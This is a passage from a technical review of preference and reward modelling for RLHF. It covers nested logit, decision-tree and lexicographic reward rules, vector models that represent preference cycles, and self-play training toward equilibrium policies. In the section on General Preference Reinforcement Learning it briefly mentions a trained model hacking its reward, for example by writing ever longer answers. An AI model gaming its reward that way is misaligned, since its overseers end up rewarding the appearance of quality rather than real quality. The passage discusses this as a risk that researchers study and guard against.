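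Nobody appears to have tested a preference tree or nested logit model in RLHF. Pitis wrote in July 2026 that RLHF with nested logit was an open direction, as far as the author knew. The closest work is *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025), which adapts choice models to train language models directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Beyond Pairwise* mentions nested logit as a possibility but tests only multinomial logit and a ranking model in which the better of two answers wins with the same probability however large the gap between them. Both models rely on a single ranking of the answers to each prompt.

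With the ranking model, a Llama model of 8 billion parameters won 53.0% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's answers on the AlpacaEval benchmark, against 40.2% with the standard pairwise method. After a correction for answer length, the figures were 42.0% and 41.2%, so longer answers may explain most of the gain. The experiment couldn't have shown a benefit from trees, because an existing reward model supplied the preferences by giving each answer a single score, so similar answers had no special effect on the labels.

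The pairwise form of nested logit would be the easiest to build. It needs an ordinary reward model for the scores and a second output that estimates λ from how similar the two answers are. This estimate must be positive and must not depend on the order of the answers. The similarity doesn't have to come from a tree, because with any such λ the model still predicts that a majority will prefer the answer with the higher score.

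A neural version of elimination by aspects would need to learn the features as well. A network could estimate, for each feature f, a number h between 0 and 1 that indicates how fully an answer has it, and set the weights from the prompt. The weight unique to A would then be

a = Σ w_f × h_f(A) × [1 − h_f(B)]

with A and B swapped for b. Subtracting b from a leaves Σ w_f × [h_f(A) − h_f(B)], so majorities would still follow total weight. This version wouldn't need a tree, since the two-option formula works for overlapping features. It would need some extra noise, however. If one answer had all of its rival's features and one more, the model would predict that it always wins, and a single annotator error would make the loss infinite.

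Developers could look for the effect before building either model. They would score a set of new comparisons with a Bradley-Terry reward model and group the pairs by score gap. If answers share branches, people should choose more consistently between similar answers than between dissimilar ones with the same gap. A convincing follow-up would use human choices among the same three or more answers to each prompt, including some choices of the best of three. It would then test whether the new model predicts held-out choices better than Bradley-Terry does.

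## Decision trees and priority rules over rated criteria

A decision tree combines criterion ratings through a sequence of yes-or-no tests, such as whether an answer's safety rating is at least 3. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the output. The branches are tests on ratings, whereas in a preference tree they are features that answers share. A decision tree can leave out brevity until an answer has passed a test on correctness, while a weighted sum always includes every criterion.

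### Trees over one answer and trees over a pair

A single-answer tree reads the ratings of one answer and outputs a reward. Each answer gets one number, so the ranking is transitive whatever the questions are. A pairwise tree reads the differences between two answers' ratings and outputs the probability of choosing the first. It can produce cycles. Take three answers with nearly equal helpfulness:

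| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 3.6 |
| B | 3.02 | 3.3 |
| C | 3.04 | 3.0 |

Suppose a pairwise tree picks the more helpful of two answers if their helpfulness ratings differ by more than 0.03, and otherwise the more correct one. This is Tversky's threshold rule in the form of a tree. Answers A and B differ by 0.02 in helpfulness, so the tree picks A, which is more correct. It picks B over C for the same reason. But C is 0.04 more helpful than A, so it picks C over A. A knockout that starts with A against B therefore ends with C, while one that starts with B against C ends with A.

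A single-answer tree can apply similar tests without this problem. For example, it could give a reward of 2 to answers with helpfulness of at least 3.03, 1 to other answers with correctness of at least 3.5, and 0 to the rest. C then gets 2, A gets 1 and B gets 0. However, a tree with eight leaves can give at most eight different rewards, so many answers tie.

Another defect of pairwise trees, which is easier to fix, is that the two answers' chances of beating each other may not add up to 100%. Suppose a tree only tests whether the first answer's helpfulness score is more than 0.03 above the second's, and gives the first answer an 85% chance of winning if it is and 35% if it isn't. The scores of A and B differ by no more than 0.03, so each answer gets a 35% chance of beating the other. Developers can fix this by running the tree in both orders and averaging the first output with one minus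 the second, which gives 50% here, but this doesn't remove cycles.

### A decision-tree reward model for chatbot answers

In January 2025, Min Li released a decision tree that compares pairs of chatbot answers. It uses HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and also chose which of two answers they preferred.

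Li first fitted a tree to the differences between the human ratings. At each step, the algorithm tries every criterion and threshold and keeps the split that most reduces the log loss in predicting people's choices. Suppose the first answer won in half of 100 pairs, which gives a total loss of 69.3. A split on helpfulness might produce two groups of 50 in which the first answer won 20% and 80% of the time, for a loss of 50.0. If the best split on correctness produced two groups of 50 with win rates of 30% and 70%, the loss would be 61.1, so the algorithm would choose helpfulness. It then repeats the search within each group. Li limited the tree to three levels after checking different depths on validation data.

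The tree for human choices split on helpfulness first, then correctness, then coherence. Li also asked 34 language models to choose between the same answers, showing each pair in both orders and discarding choices that changed with the order. GPT-4o's tree used the same sequence of criteria as the human one, while the tree for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B split on verbosity first.

The evidence doesn't support reading these trees as the steps by which people decide. The choices of an annotator who used a weighted sum with a large weight on helpfulness would also produce a tree with helpfulness at the top. And in HelpSteer2, "helpfulness" means the overall helpfulness of the answer, so comparing two answers on it is close to asking which one is better.

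The reward model needs no human ratings for new answers. Li took an existing Bradley-Terry reward model with 27 billion parameters and retrained its last layer to predict the five ratings, as in ArmoRM. A three-level tree then turns the differences between two answers' predicted ratings into a choice. It splits on helpfulness first, with thresholds of about ±0.03, the size used in the example above. Two whole-number ratings that close must be equal, but two predicted ratings can still differ, so replacing human ratings with predicted ones makes cycles possible.

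The model scored 95.4 on RewardBench, compared with 94.3 for the model it started from. A version with 8 billion parameters scored 94.5, compared with 93.1. In both cases, errors fell by about a fifth. Li's comparison doesn't include a version that combines the same five outputs by a weighted sum, so the gains may come from the extra ratings rather than the tree. RewardBench 2 has since superseded the benchmark, and the scores don't show how the model would compare with current ones. They also wouldn't reveal cycles, because RewardBench only tests whether a model prefers one answer to another.

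### Reward trees in control tasks

Tree-structured rewards have an older history in simulated control tasks, where people compare two recorded runs of, say, a car driving to a goal. These are single-answer trees: they read the position, speed and so on at one moment and output a reward, and a run's total is the sum over its moments. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learned the splits from comparisons in four steps:

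1. Estimate one overall score for each run from the comparisons.
2. Spread each run's score evenly over its moments, and set each leaf's reward to the average for the moments that reach it.
3. Keep adding the split that most reduces the squared error of these averages.
4. Remove the splits again one at a time, and keep the tree that best predicts the comparisons after a penalty for each leaf.

The second step is the weak one, since a single moment may account for a run's success. With comparisons from 62 people, the method worked on two of four tasks, landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum. It failed on the driving task, where the car always started out facing right and most of the successful runs drove straight ahead. The tree therefore penalised leaving a narrow corridor, and within the corridor it rewarded facing away from the goal. Bewley and Lecue could find the mistake by reading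 the tree.

Later versions tied the fitting more directly to the comparisons. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) chose splits to reduce the number of comparisons the tree predicted wrongly. Its trees were competitive with neural networks but slightly worse overall. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) used the Bradley-Terry likelihood to estimate the scores of whole runs.

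All of these methods build the tree in stages, because a yes-or-no split gives gradient descent nothing to adjust gradually. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, replaced each question with a probability of going left:

P(left) = σ(β × (w · x + b))

where x is the input, w and b are learned, σ is the logistic function and a larger β makes the split sharper. The reward is the average over all leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one:

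r(x) = Σ P(reaching leaf) × reward at leaf

This formula is smooth, so ordinary training with the Bradley-Terry loss can adjust every split and leaf at once. The reward still depends on one input at a time, and the ranking stays transitive.

A weighted average of all the leaves is hard to interpret, however, so getting an explanation requires using only the most likely leaf. In a simple task, balancing a pole on a cart, a controller trained on the single-leaf reward still reached the maximum of 200 steps. On two Atari games, the best trees used the average over leaves and still did worse than a neural network, with typical scores of 29 against 49 in Breakout and 95 against 255 in Beam Rider.

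The pole task also shows that a readable tree can reveal a flaw in the learned reward before anyone trains a controller on it. The preferences required the cart to stay within a marked range, but in the training data the pole nearly always fell before the cart left that range. The tree had splits for the pole's angle but no clear one for the cart's position. When the cart started at the edge of the range, controllers trained on the tree lasted about 8 steps, compared with 172 for one trained on the true reward. A neural network learned the same wrong reward, but its error became apparent only in that test.

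### Inferring a strict order of criteria

Instructions that only list criteria leave conflicts between them unresolved. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) includes a prompt that requires the language model acting as judge to return "underdetermined" when some criteria favour one answer, others favour the other, and the rubric has no rule for trade-offs. A strict priority order, which is Tversky's rule with a threshold of zero, settles every such conflict by the most important criterion on which the answers differ.

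Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, worked out when a weighted sum can imitate such a rule. For every criterion, this must hold:

weight × smallest step on the criterion > total of (weight × full range) over all less important criteria

A weighted sum reproduces a strict priority among criteria only if the smallest step on any criterion outweighs the largest possible combined difference on all the less important ones. If three criteria are rated in whole numbers from 0 to 4 and the least important has weight 1, the next must have a weight above 4, such as 5, and the most important must then have a weight above 24, such as 25. With ratings in hundredths of a point, the weights would have to be about 160,801, 401 and 1. If ratings can take any value, no weights are large enough, so a reward model that predicts unrounded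 ratings can only approximate a strict priority with a weighted sum.

Weights of 1,000, 10 and 1 would produce the same choices as 25, 5 and 1. Kohli and Jedidi warn against reading such weights as rates of exchange between criteria, because no criterion is traded for another.

Bradley-Terry also may not fit even when weights exist. An annotator who follows a strict order but makes mistakes in 5% of comparisons, no matter how far apart the answers are, has a cycle sum of 2.94. In the gamble experiments, a constant rate of choosing the larger prize ruled out a Bradley-Terry score in the same way. The annotator's order is consistent, but the sizes of the fitted score gaps mean little.

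To infer the order from choices, Kohli and Jedidi use a greedy algorithm. For each criterion, it counts the choices in which the person picked the option with the lower rating. It puts the criterion with the fewest such choices first, then looks for the best tie-breaker among the remaining criteria, and so on. If some order explains every choice, the algorithm finds one. This guarantee doesn't hold when the data contain errors, but the algorithm still did well in simulations, where the average rank correlation between the true and inferred orders was 0.97 when 5% of choices were wrong and 0.85 when 20% were.

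They applied it to 69 business students who had each rated 16 hypothetical laptops. About two-thirds fitted some kind of priority rule, but only one in five fitted the standard one. The largest group, 28 students, treated some levels as equal. Most of them preferred a Dell or a Compaq to an unbranded laptop but didn't care which of the two they got. Others ranked levels instead of whole criteria. One student looked for a Dell first, then a low price, and only then preferred a Compaq to an unbranded laptop.

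Unlike Tversky's threshold rule, treating levels as equal can't cause cycles, because every laptop still has a fixed place in a single order.

The two-thirds figure probably overestimates how many people refuse trade-offs. Kohli and Jedidi assigned a student to a priority rule unless a weighted sum fitted significantly better. With 16 laptops, there are at most 120 pairs to compare, which is too few to detect a modest difference in fit.

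Yee, Dahan and colleagues (2007), in *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference*, showed how to find the best priority order of features even when the data contain errors. Adding a feature to the end of a priority list affects only the options that are still tied, and which options are tied doesn't depend on the order of the earlier features. The algorithm therefore needs to store only one best order for each set of features. With 16 features, there are 65,536 sets, compared with about 21 trillion orders. The search took under two seconds per person, whereas checking every order would have taken an estimated 14 years.

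They tested the inferred rules on new comparisons by 339 people choosing smartphones and 201 choosing computers. The table shows how many held-out pairs each model predicted correctly:

| Data | Priority rule | Weighted sum | Weighted sum with no weight over four times another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 74.5% | 74.3% | About 70% |
| Computers | 79.0% | 82.7% | 66.4% |

Yee and colleagues emphasise the last column, where the priority rule predicted at least as well as the restricted weighted sum for more than half the people in each study. That is a weak benchmark, because the restricted model can't represent someone who values one feature six times as much as another, even though such a person still makes trade-offs. The unrestricted weighted sum is a stronger benchmark, and it predicted clearly better than the priority rule in the computer study. But it can also imitate a priority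 rule, so neither comparison shows how people decide.

The priority rule beat the restricted weighted sum for 62% of people when they had to rank all 32 phones, but for only 50% when they could first narrow the phones down to those they would consider. Annotators may similarly rely more on strict priorities when the comparisons are tiring.

### Harmlessness before helpfulness

Developers can also impose a priority instead of inferring one. *SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026; first released in November 2025) puts harmlessness strictly before helpfulness. A language model writes several answers to a risky prompt, scores them on both criteria and writes an improved answer. The method keeps the prompt only if the improved answer beats all the others on both criteria. It then builds training pairs that favor the more harmless answer, or the more helpful one if both are equally harmless. These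 pairs train the language model directly, without a separate reward model.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the results for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of risky prompts were:

| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.62 | 5.23 |
| Weighted combination, 9 to 1 for harmlessness | 9.90 | 6.17 |
| Self-criticism | 9.65 | 7.68 |
| Strict priority | 9.90 | 7.14 |

The strict priority was as safe as the safest alternative and more helpful. But when the researchers tested the same trained model on different prompts, harmlessness rose from 8.22 to 9.29 while helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26.

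It is unclear how much of the success comes from the priority rule. The improved answer is better on both criteria, so any sensible rule would prefer it in every pair that includes it. The criteria conflict only in pairs of the other answers, and the training formula weights those pairs oddly. A pair's weight grows with the difference between the two answers' total scores. If the winner is 2 points more harmless and 2 points less helpful, the totals are equal and the pair has no effect. If the winner is 1 point more harmless and 7 points less helpful, the totals differ by 6 points and the pair gets a large weight. The method therefore strongly favors harmlessness in a case where many people would give up 1 point of it for 7 points of helpfulness.

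Other recent training methods loosen the priority, sometimes more than their names suggest. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to propose scientific ideas with a reward it calls lexicographic, based on a checklist of five primary and four secondary items. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number of all items it meets. This is meant to encourage progress early in training, but it can reverse the stated priority. For example, an idea that meets three primary and all four secondary items gets 7, while one that meets all nine gets 5.

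### What strict priorities cost

Strict priority rules depend on small differences that a reward model can't measure reliably. Suppose two answers are equally helpful, and each predicted helpfulness rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two predictions will differ by more than 0.03 in about 83% of such pairs. A tree that compares correctness only when the helpfulness ratings are within 0.03 of each other would decide most of these pairs by prediction error.

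Developers can handle small differences in three ways, each with its own weakness:

| Rule for the top criterion | Can it cycle? | Effect of small rating errors |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference decides | No | They decide pairs that are nearly tied |
| Only differences above a margin decide | Yes | They flip pairs near the margin |
| Sort each answer's rating into classes first | No | They flip answers near a class boundary |

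*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses the third approach. Its reward is a weighted sum of criterion scores between 0 and 1, but the reward is zero if an answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or gets less than full marks on two of them. This is meant to stop an answer from making up for failing an essential criterion by doing well on non-essential ones. If one essential criterion has half the total weight and the answer is perfect on everything else, a score of 0.50 on that criterion gives a reward of 0.75, but 0.49 gives zero. A small inconsistency in the grader can therefore eliminate the whole reward during training.

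Lower-priority criteria also get less influence than developers may want. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) trained a student model on mathematics with correctness first, quality of reasoning second and conciseness third. Each criterion has its own expert model, and the student learns from the expert for the first criterion on which its answer falls short. The student matched the experts' gains in correctness and reasoning but achieved only 46.9% of the possible gain in conciseness. That may be a good tradeoff in mathematics, where a short answer is useless if it is wrong.

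In other tasks, the lower criteria carry information that the top one lacks. In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a main reward for each task and secondary rewards, such as one for length. Dropping the secondary rewards raised the maths score by 7.9 points but lowered the writing score by 5.3. Their method keeps the secondary rewards but never uses them to favour an answer with a lower main reward, however small the gap. By default, it also doesn't use them to rank answers with full marks on the main reward, which can be most of the acceptable answers. An adaptive version lifts this second restriction when a secondary reward has tended to agree with the main one.

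A strict rule that puts harmlessness first can sacrifice a lot of helpfulness for a slight gain in harmlessness. If one answer scores 9.0 for harmlessness and 2 for helpfulness, and another scores 8.9 and 9, the rule picks the first. A large but finite weight on harmlessness avoids this. If one point of harmlessness counts as much as ten points of helpfulness, the second answer wins, because its 0.1 disadvantage in harmlessness offsets only one of its seven extra points of helpfulness. An error of 0.1 in a harmlessness rating still shifts the comparison by the equivalent of one point of helpfulness, but it doesn't stop helpfulness from counting.

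## Vector models that represent cycles, and how to train on them

Weighted sums and preference trees rule out majority cycles, while mixtures and pairwise decision trees can produce them as a side effect. A skew-symmetric preference model represents cycles directly. It gives each answer a vector instead of a score and calculates the log odds of preferring A to B from the two vectors. The formula changes sign when the answers swap places, so if the log odds of A over B are 0.7, those of B over A are −0.7, and the two probabilities always add up to 100%.

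### Three vectors in a plane

In the simplest version, each vector has two numbers. If A has the vector (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), then

log odds of A over B = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

The size of the result is the area of the parallelogram with the two vectors as sides. It is positive if turning anticlockwise from A reaches B in less than half a turn. Three evenly spaced vectors of length 1 therefore behave like rock, paper and scissors:

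| Answer | Vector | Usually beats |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | B |
| B | (−0.5, 0.866) | C |
| C | (−0.5, −0.866) | A |

For A over B, the formula gives a score of 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866, which corresponds to a 70.4% probability that A is preferred. The other two comparisons in the cycle give the same result. Shrinking every vector to a length of about 0.895 lowers each probability to two thirds, which matches the two-to-one majorities among the three annotators in the Condorcet example.

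Bradley-Terry is the special case where the second number is 1 for every answer. The formula then becomes a₁ − b₁, an ordinary score difference. All the vectors point into the upper half of the plane, where their directions give a consistent order, so the preferences can't form a cycle.

Vectors in the upper half of the plane can also fit choices that have a consistent order but that Bradley-Terry scores can't fit exactly. In Xing's example, the log odds were 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C, and the Bradley-Terry fit wrongly ranked B first. The vectors (0.4, 0.2), (2, 2) and (0, 1) reproduce all three log odds exactly and keep A first. A vector model can therefore fit data better than a single score even when the data contain no cycle.

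Researchers first used such models for games and sports. The Blade-Chest model gives each player one vector for attack (the blade) and another for vulnerability (the chest). When each vector has only one number, the model is the formula above. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2017) extends the model and adds a term for each player's own strength.

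### The General Preference Model

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, applied the idea to language models. Their General Preference Model, first released in 2024, reads a prompt and one answer and outputs a vector of 2k numbers, which are coordinates in k separate planes. Apart from a constant multiplier,

log odds of A over B = Σ λₗ(x) × (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁ in plane l)

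The weights λₗ(x) are never negative and depend only on the prompt x. Training uses ordinary comparisons and the same kind of loss as Bradley-Terry.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the model can represent any set of pairwise preferences among k answers if it uses 2k numbers per answer. The first k numbers identify the answer, with a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere. The other k are half the answer's log odds against each of the k answers. The formula picks out half the log odds of A over B and subtracts half the log odds of B over A, which gives the full log odds of A over B.

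This construction is a lookup table, so it doesn't show that a short vector is enough or that the model will predict preferences between new answers. The models in the experiments used only two to eight numbers per answer. With ten answers and two numbers per answer, the formula has 17 free parameters, compared with nine for Bradley-Terry and 45 for an unrestricted set of probabilities.

The main practical advantage of the vector model is that it needs less computation. To compare every pair among 100 answers, it runs the network 100 times and then does a little arithmetic. A preference model that reads both answers together can also represent cycles, but it needs 4,950 runs. If it reads the answers one after the other, its result may also change when their order changes, which the vector formula rules out.

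Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model could learn cycles by building some from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They chose three answers and switched the criterion between pairs so that the preferences formed a cycle. The vector model correctly predicted 100% of the comparisons on all four versions of this test, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. A single score could get at most two out of three right, or 66.7%. The result shows that the model can learn a cycle, but the researchers created these cycles themselves, so it isn't evidence that people's preferences contain them.

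### Why the dimensions are not criteria

The model is trained without criterion labels, so its planes need not correspond to criteria, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may capture aspects such as helpfulness, correctness and style. The formula also gives the coordinates no fixed meaning, because rotating all the vectors in a plane by the same angle changes the coordinates but no choice probability. If the planes have equal weights, one can also mix them with each other without changing any prediction.

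One plane can represent any number of criteria combined by a fixed weighted sum, because the sum is an ordinary score, so the number of planes doesn't measure the number of criteria either. A developer who wants a safety output still needs safety ratings, or comparisons that annotators made specifically on safety.

### Adding an ordinary score

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the General Preference Model can be a poor fit when one answer is better than every answer in a cycle. If its vectors lie in a single plane, the model can't represent this at all. The three vectors in the rock-paper-scissors example add up to zero, so the log odds of a fourth answer D against A, B and C must also add up to zero, which means D can't beat all three.

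A second plane solves the problem in this example. A, B and C keep their coordinates in the first plane and each get (0, 1) in the second, while D gets (0, 0) in the first and (1, 0) in the second. The cycle among A, B and C stays the same, and D beats each of them with log odds of 1, or 73.1% of the time.

Huang and colleagues also claim that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle makes a dominant answer impossible to represent. Their proof fixes the cycle's vectors in advance and repeats the same arrangement in every plane. This shows only that a bad arrangement can rule out a dominant answer, because a model could arrange the vectors differently. A fixed number of dimensions can still be too few if the model must match many exact probabilities at once.

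Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model makes room for a dominant answer from the start:

log odds of A over B = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic term

Here r is an ordinary score, and the cyclic term is the General Preference Model's formula. A shared language model has one output for r and another for the vector, and a third part sets the cyclic term's weights from the prompt. The score stays within fixed limits, and each vector has length 1. An answer with a high enough score beats every answer in a cycle, whatever the vectors are.

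The ordinary score is equivalent to an extra plane with the coordinates (r, 1), so a General Preference Model with two more dimensions can represent everything the hybrid can. The hybrid's advantage is that the ranking doesn't have to be learned inside the vectors.

Huang and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback prompts with three answers in a cycle and a fourth that beat all three. The hybrid learned the dominant answer faster than a four-number General Preference Model and ended with higher accuracy. The two-number version failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the geometry.

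On RewardBench 2, where a reward model usually has to pick the best of four answers, the average scores were:

| Model | Numbers per answer | Gemma 2B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 1 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| General Preference Model | 2 | 55.3 | 70.1 |
| General Preference Model | 4 | 56.4 | 69.7 |
| Hybrid | 2 + 1 | 57.6 | 71.0 |
| Hybrid | 4 + 1 | 57.1 | 70.7 |

### Real cycles or extra capacity?

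The benchmark has no cycles, so these gains can't come from predicting them. Its labels put correct answers above incorrect ones, so a perfect single score would get every comparison right. Training on cyclic preferences could still help indirectly, if the vector captured the inconsistencies and left a cleaner ranking. But extra outputs, a different training process or uneven log odds without cycles could also explain the improvement.

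Huang and colleagues emphasise their results on the part of RewardBench 2 where each prompt has several equally good answers. The hybrid scored 39.2% against Bradley-Terry's 37.3% with Gemma, and 74.5% against 73.5% with Llama. The unrounded percentages match a test of 102 prompts, so the hybrid got two more prompts right with Gemma and one more with Llama.

The earlier gains of the General Preference Model also depended on the baseline. Huang and colleagues retrained it and Bradley-Terry on similar data and tested them on the original RewardBench:

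| Language model and study | Bradley-Terry | Two-number vector | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, original study | 74.9 | 80.3 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 2B, retrained | 79.8 | 81.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 8B, original study | 90.6 | 91.4 | 0.8 |
| Llama 8B, retrained | 90.5 | 91.1 | 0.7 |

The vector model scored about the same in both studies. The advantage with Gemma shrank because the retrained Bradley-Terry model was much better.

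The hybrid's cyclic term also ranks answers. It would be purely cyclic if the vectors averaged to zero, because no answer would then have an advantage over the average opponent. In one trained Gemma model, however, the average vector was about (0.13, −0.51). The rule that vectors must have length 1 is meant to help separate the hybrid's two parts, but removing it raised the larger Llama version's score from 70.7 to 71.3.

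A better control would be a two-number vector model whose second coordinate is always positive. It would have as many outputs as the unrestricted model but couldn't represent cycles. If it predicted people's choices equally well, the ability to represent cycles would not explain the gains. The unrestricted model should also be tested on whether it predicts cycles in new human comparisons, preferably with one person judging all three pairs.

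Sports and games offer some evidence on when the extra flexibility helps. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) directly fits the table of log odds for a fixed set of players. Instead of choosing a number of planes in advance, it limits the table's complexity by capping the sum of the table's singular values, which measure how strongly each plane contributes. The fitting problem is convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck in a merely local optimum.

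They prove that the average squared error in the estimated probabilities is at most proportional to

complexity × √(1 / (p × n))

where n is the number of players and p is roughly the share of pairs that have played each other. No method can improve on this rate in general. The test results were:

| Data | Players | Pairs that had played | Bradley-Terry accuracy | Lee and Chen's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
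| *StarCraft II* | 1,958 | 1.9% | 71.3% | 76.6% |
| Men's professional tennis | 723 | 6.4% | 65.8% | 65.2% |

The flexible model did much better on *StarCraft II*, a video game in which strategies can counter one another, and slightly worse on tennis. The fitted probabilities for *StarCraft II* violated transitivity in 70% of triples, but Lee and Chen define transitivity strictly. A triple counts as a violation if a player does at least as well against the stronger of two opponents as against the weaker one, even if the three players don't form a cycle.

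The method would suit leaderboards, where the same language models meet repeatedly. It can't score a new answer, because it learns a separate row of the table for each competitor and doesn't use the answer's text.

### A policy that no rival usually beats

With an ordinary reward model, training can aim for the answer with the highest reward. In a cycle, every answer loses to another, so none is best. Training usually aims instead for a policy (a probability for each possible answer) that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy always exists, and game theorists call it a Nash equilibrium or, in this setting, also a von Neumann winner.

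For the annotator who switches criteria 60/40, A beats B 55.4% of the time, B beats C 55.4% and C beats A 52.9%. Let a, b and c be the probabilities with which the policy gives each answer. A rival that always answers A gains 5.4 percentage points over an even split when the policy answers B, and loses 2.9 when it answers C. A rival that always answers B gains 5.4 points against C and loses 5.4 against A. For neither rival to have an advantage,

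5.4 × b = 2.9 × c and 5.4 × c = 5.4 × a

The solution is to answer A and C 39.6% of the time each and B 20.9%. A rival that always answers C also wins exactly half the time. If all three majorities were the same size, the policy would choose each answer a third of the time.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without exact ties, the equilibrium policy mixes answers if and only if no single answer beats all the others. So if D beats A, B and C, the policy always answers D, even if the other three form a cycle. They also prove that a mixed equilibrium uses at least three answers. With only two, a rival policy could come out ahead by always giving the one that beats the other.

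Mixing becomes common when a few annotators each rank many answers at random. With three annotators, the chance that one answer beats all the others falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of answers.

Mixing, which Liu and colleagues present as a way to preserve minority preferences, does so only when there is no overall winner. If A and B are the only two answers and 60% of people prefer A, the equilibrium always gives A, even though 40% prefer B.

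### Training by self-play

Developers can't solve this game exactly, because a language model can give an enormous number of answers. They use self-play instead. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, the preference model compares them with one another, and training makes the more successful answers more likely. A common update is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(η × average result against the current policy)

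where η sets the size of the step. If A becomes too common in the cycle above, C does well because it beats A. Once C is common, B does well, and then A again. The current policy can therefore keep circling, and the usual proofs concern the average of the policies from all rounds. The experiments described below ran for only a few rounds and tested the latest policy, so those proofs don't cover it.

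The "result" in the update can be a win rate or log odds. Zhang and colleagues use log odds in their method, General Preference Optimization. The choice changes the equilibrium when majorities differ in size. Suppose A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The equilibrium policy answers C 71% of the time with win rates and 85% with log odds. A rival that always answers B would win about 54.8% of comparisons against the log-odds policy, so that policy no longer meets the original goal.

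In their tests, training with the vector model often made answers longer. After three rounds with 8-billion-parameter preference models, the language model trained this way won 41.5% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 38.6% for the one trained with a Bradley-Terry model. Its answers averaged 3,249 tokens, against 1,969. After a correction for length, its win rate was lower than the Bradley-Terry version's, at 39.0% against 40.4%.

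Huang and colleagues got better results by starting with the ordinary score and adding the cyclic term gradually:

| Round | Multiplier on the ordinary score | Multiplier on the cyclic term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

After three rounds, the length-corrected win rate with Gemma-based preference models was 44.8%, compared with 43.0% for constant weights and 40.1% for Bradley-Terry. With Llama-based preference models, the rates were 41.9%, 40.6% and 40.6%. Starting with the cyclic term instead lowered the Llama result to 38.7%. The cyclic term never reached its full weight in the best runs, so those runs are weak evidence that representing cycles improves training.

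The largest reported gain comes from Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*. The language model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a fixed General Preference Model places them in three planes. Training then calculates one number per answer:

1. In each plane, average the answer's results against the other seven.
2. Rescale these averages so that every plane has the same spread.
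3. Add them up, using the prompt's weights.

The method also monitors how much of the variation among answers comes from each plane. If one plane's share grows too much, a controller reduces its weight and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the original language model. This is meant to keep the model being trained from hacking the reward, for example by writing ever longer answers.

After three passes through the training prompts, the new method's length-corrected win rate was 56.5%, compared with 41.9% for similar training with a Bradley-Terry model. Without the length correction, the gap fell from 14.6 points to 7.8. The new method's answers were also shorter, at 1,600 tokens against 1,893. An automated judge decided all the comparisons, and the experiments started from one language model, Llama 3 8B.

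The method reached 44.2% with one plane, 51.9% with two and 56.5% with three; adding more didn't help. A single plane can already represent a cycle such as rock-paper-scissors, although Umer and colleagues treat the one-plane version as equivalent to a scalar reward. The improvement from one plane to three therefore can't be credited to the ability to represent cycles. Rescaling the planes together instead of separately lowered the result to 52.3%, and turning off the controller caused a drop of 3.7 points. Much of the method's success seems to come from limiting how much any one plane can dominate. Rescaling also changes the game, so there may still be a rival that usually beats the trained policy.

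### Randomising over a measurement error

A mixed policy makes sense if people's preferences really form a cycle, but if the cycle is an estimation error, the policy randomises for no good reason. Suppose people prefer A to B 55% of the time, B to C 55% and A to C 52%. A beats both of its rivals, so the right policy always answers A. Now suppose the preference model predicts 49% instead of 52% for A against C. Its predictions then form a cycle, and the equilibrium policy answers A 45.5% of the time, B 9.1% and C 45.5%, even though people prefer both other answers to C.

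Such an error is easy to make. If A beats C in 52% of comparisons overall, C would still win more often than A in about 31% of samples of 100 independent comparisons. Confirming that 52% majority by the standard of Toyoda's test would take roughly 2,650 comparisons of the pair. The Chatbot Arena votes didn't establish any majority cycle, so developers have little reason to trust one that appears only in a model's predictions.

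The damage to win rates is limited. If every predicted probability is within three percentage points of the true value, no other policy can beat the resulting policy more than 53% of the time. In this example, always answering A would beat it 51.4% of the time.

But win rates don't measure harm. C might be an unsafe answer that wins 48% of comparisons with A because annotators often judge by helpfulness. A policy that gives C almost half the time would lose few comparisons and still do a lot of harm. To reduce this risk, developers could penalise the cyclic term of a hybrid model during training, so that the model uses a ranking unless the comparisons clearly support a cycle.

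## When a consistent reward scale can be recovered

Penalising the cyclic term pushes a hybrid model towards a single ranking, but a ranking is only the weakest kind of reward scale. Three kinds matter here:

| Scale | Changes that preserve its meaning | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
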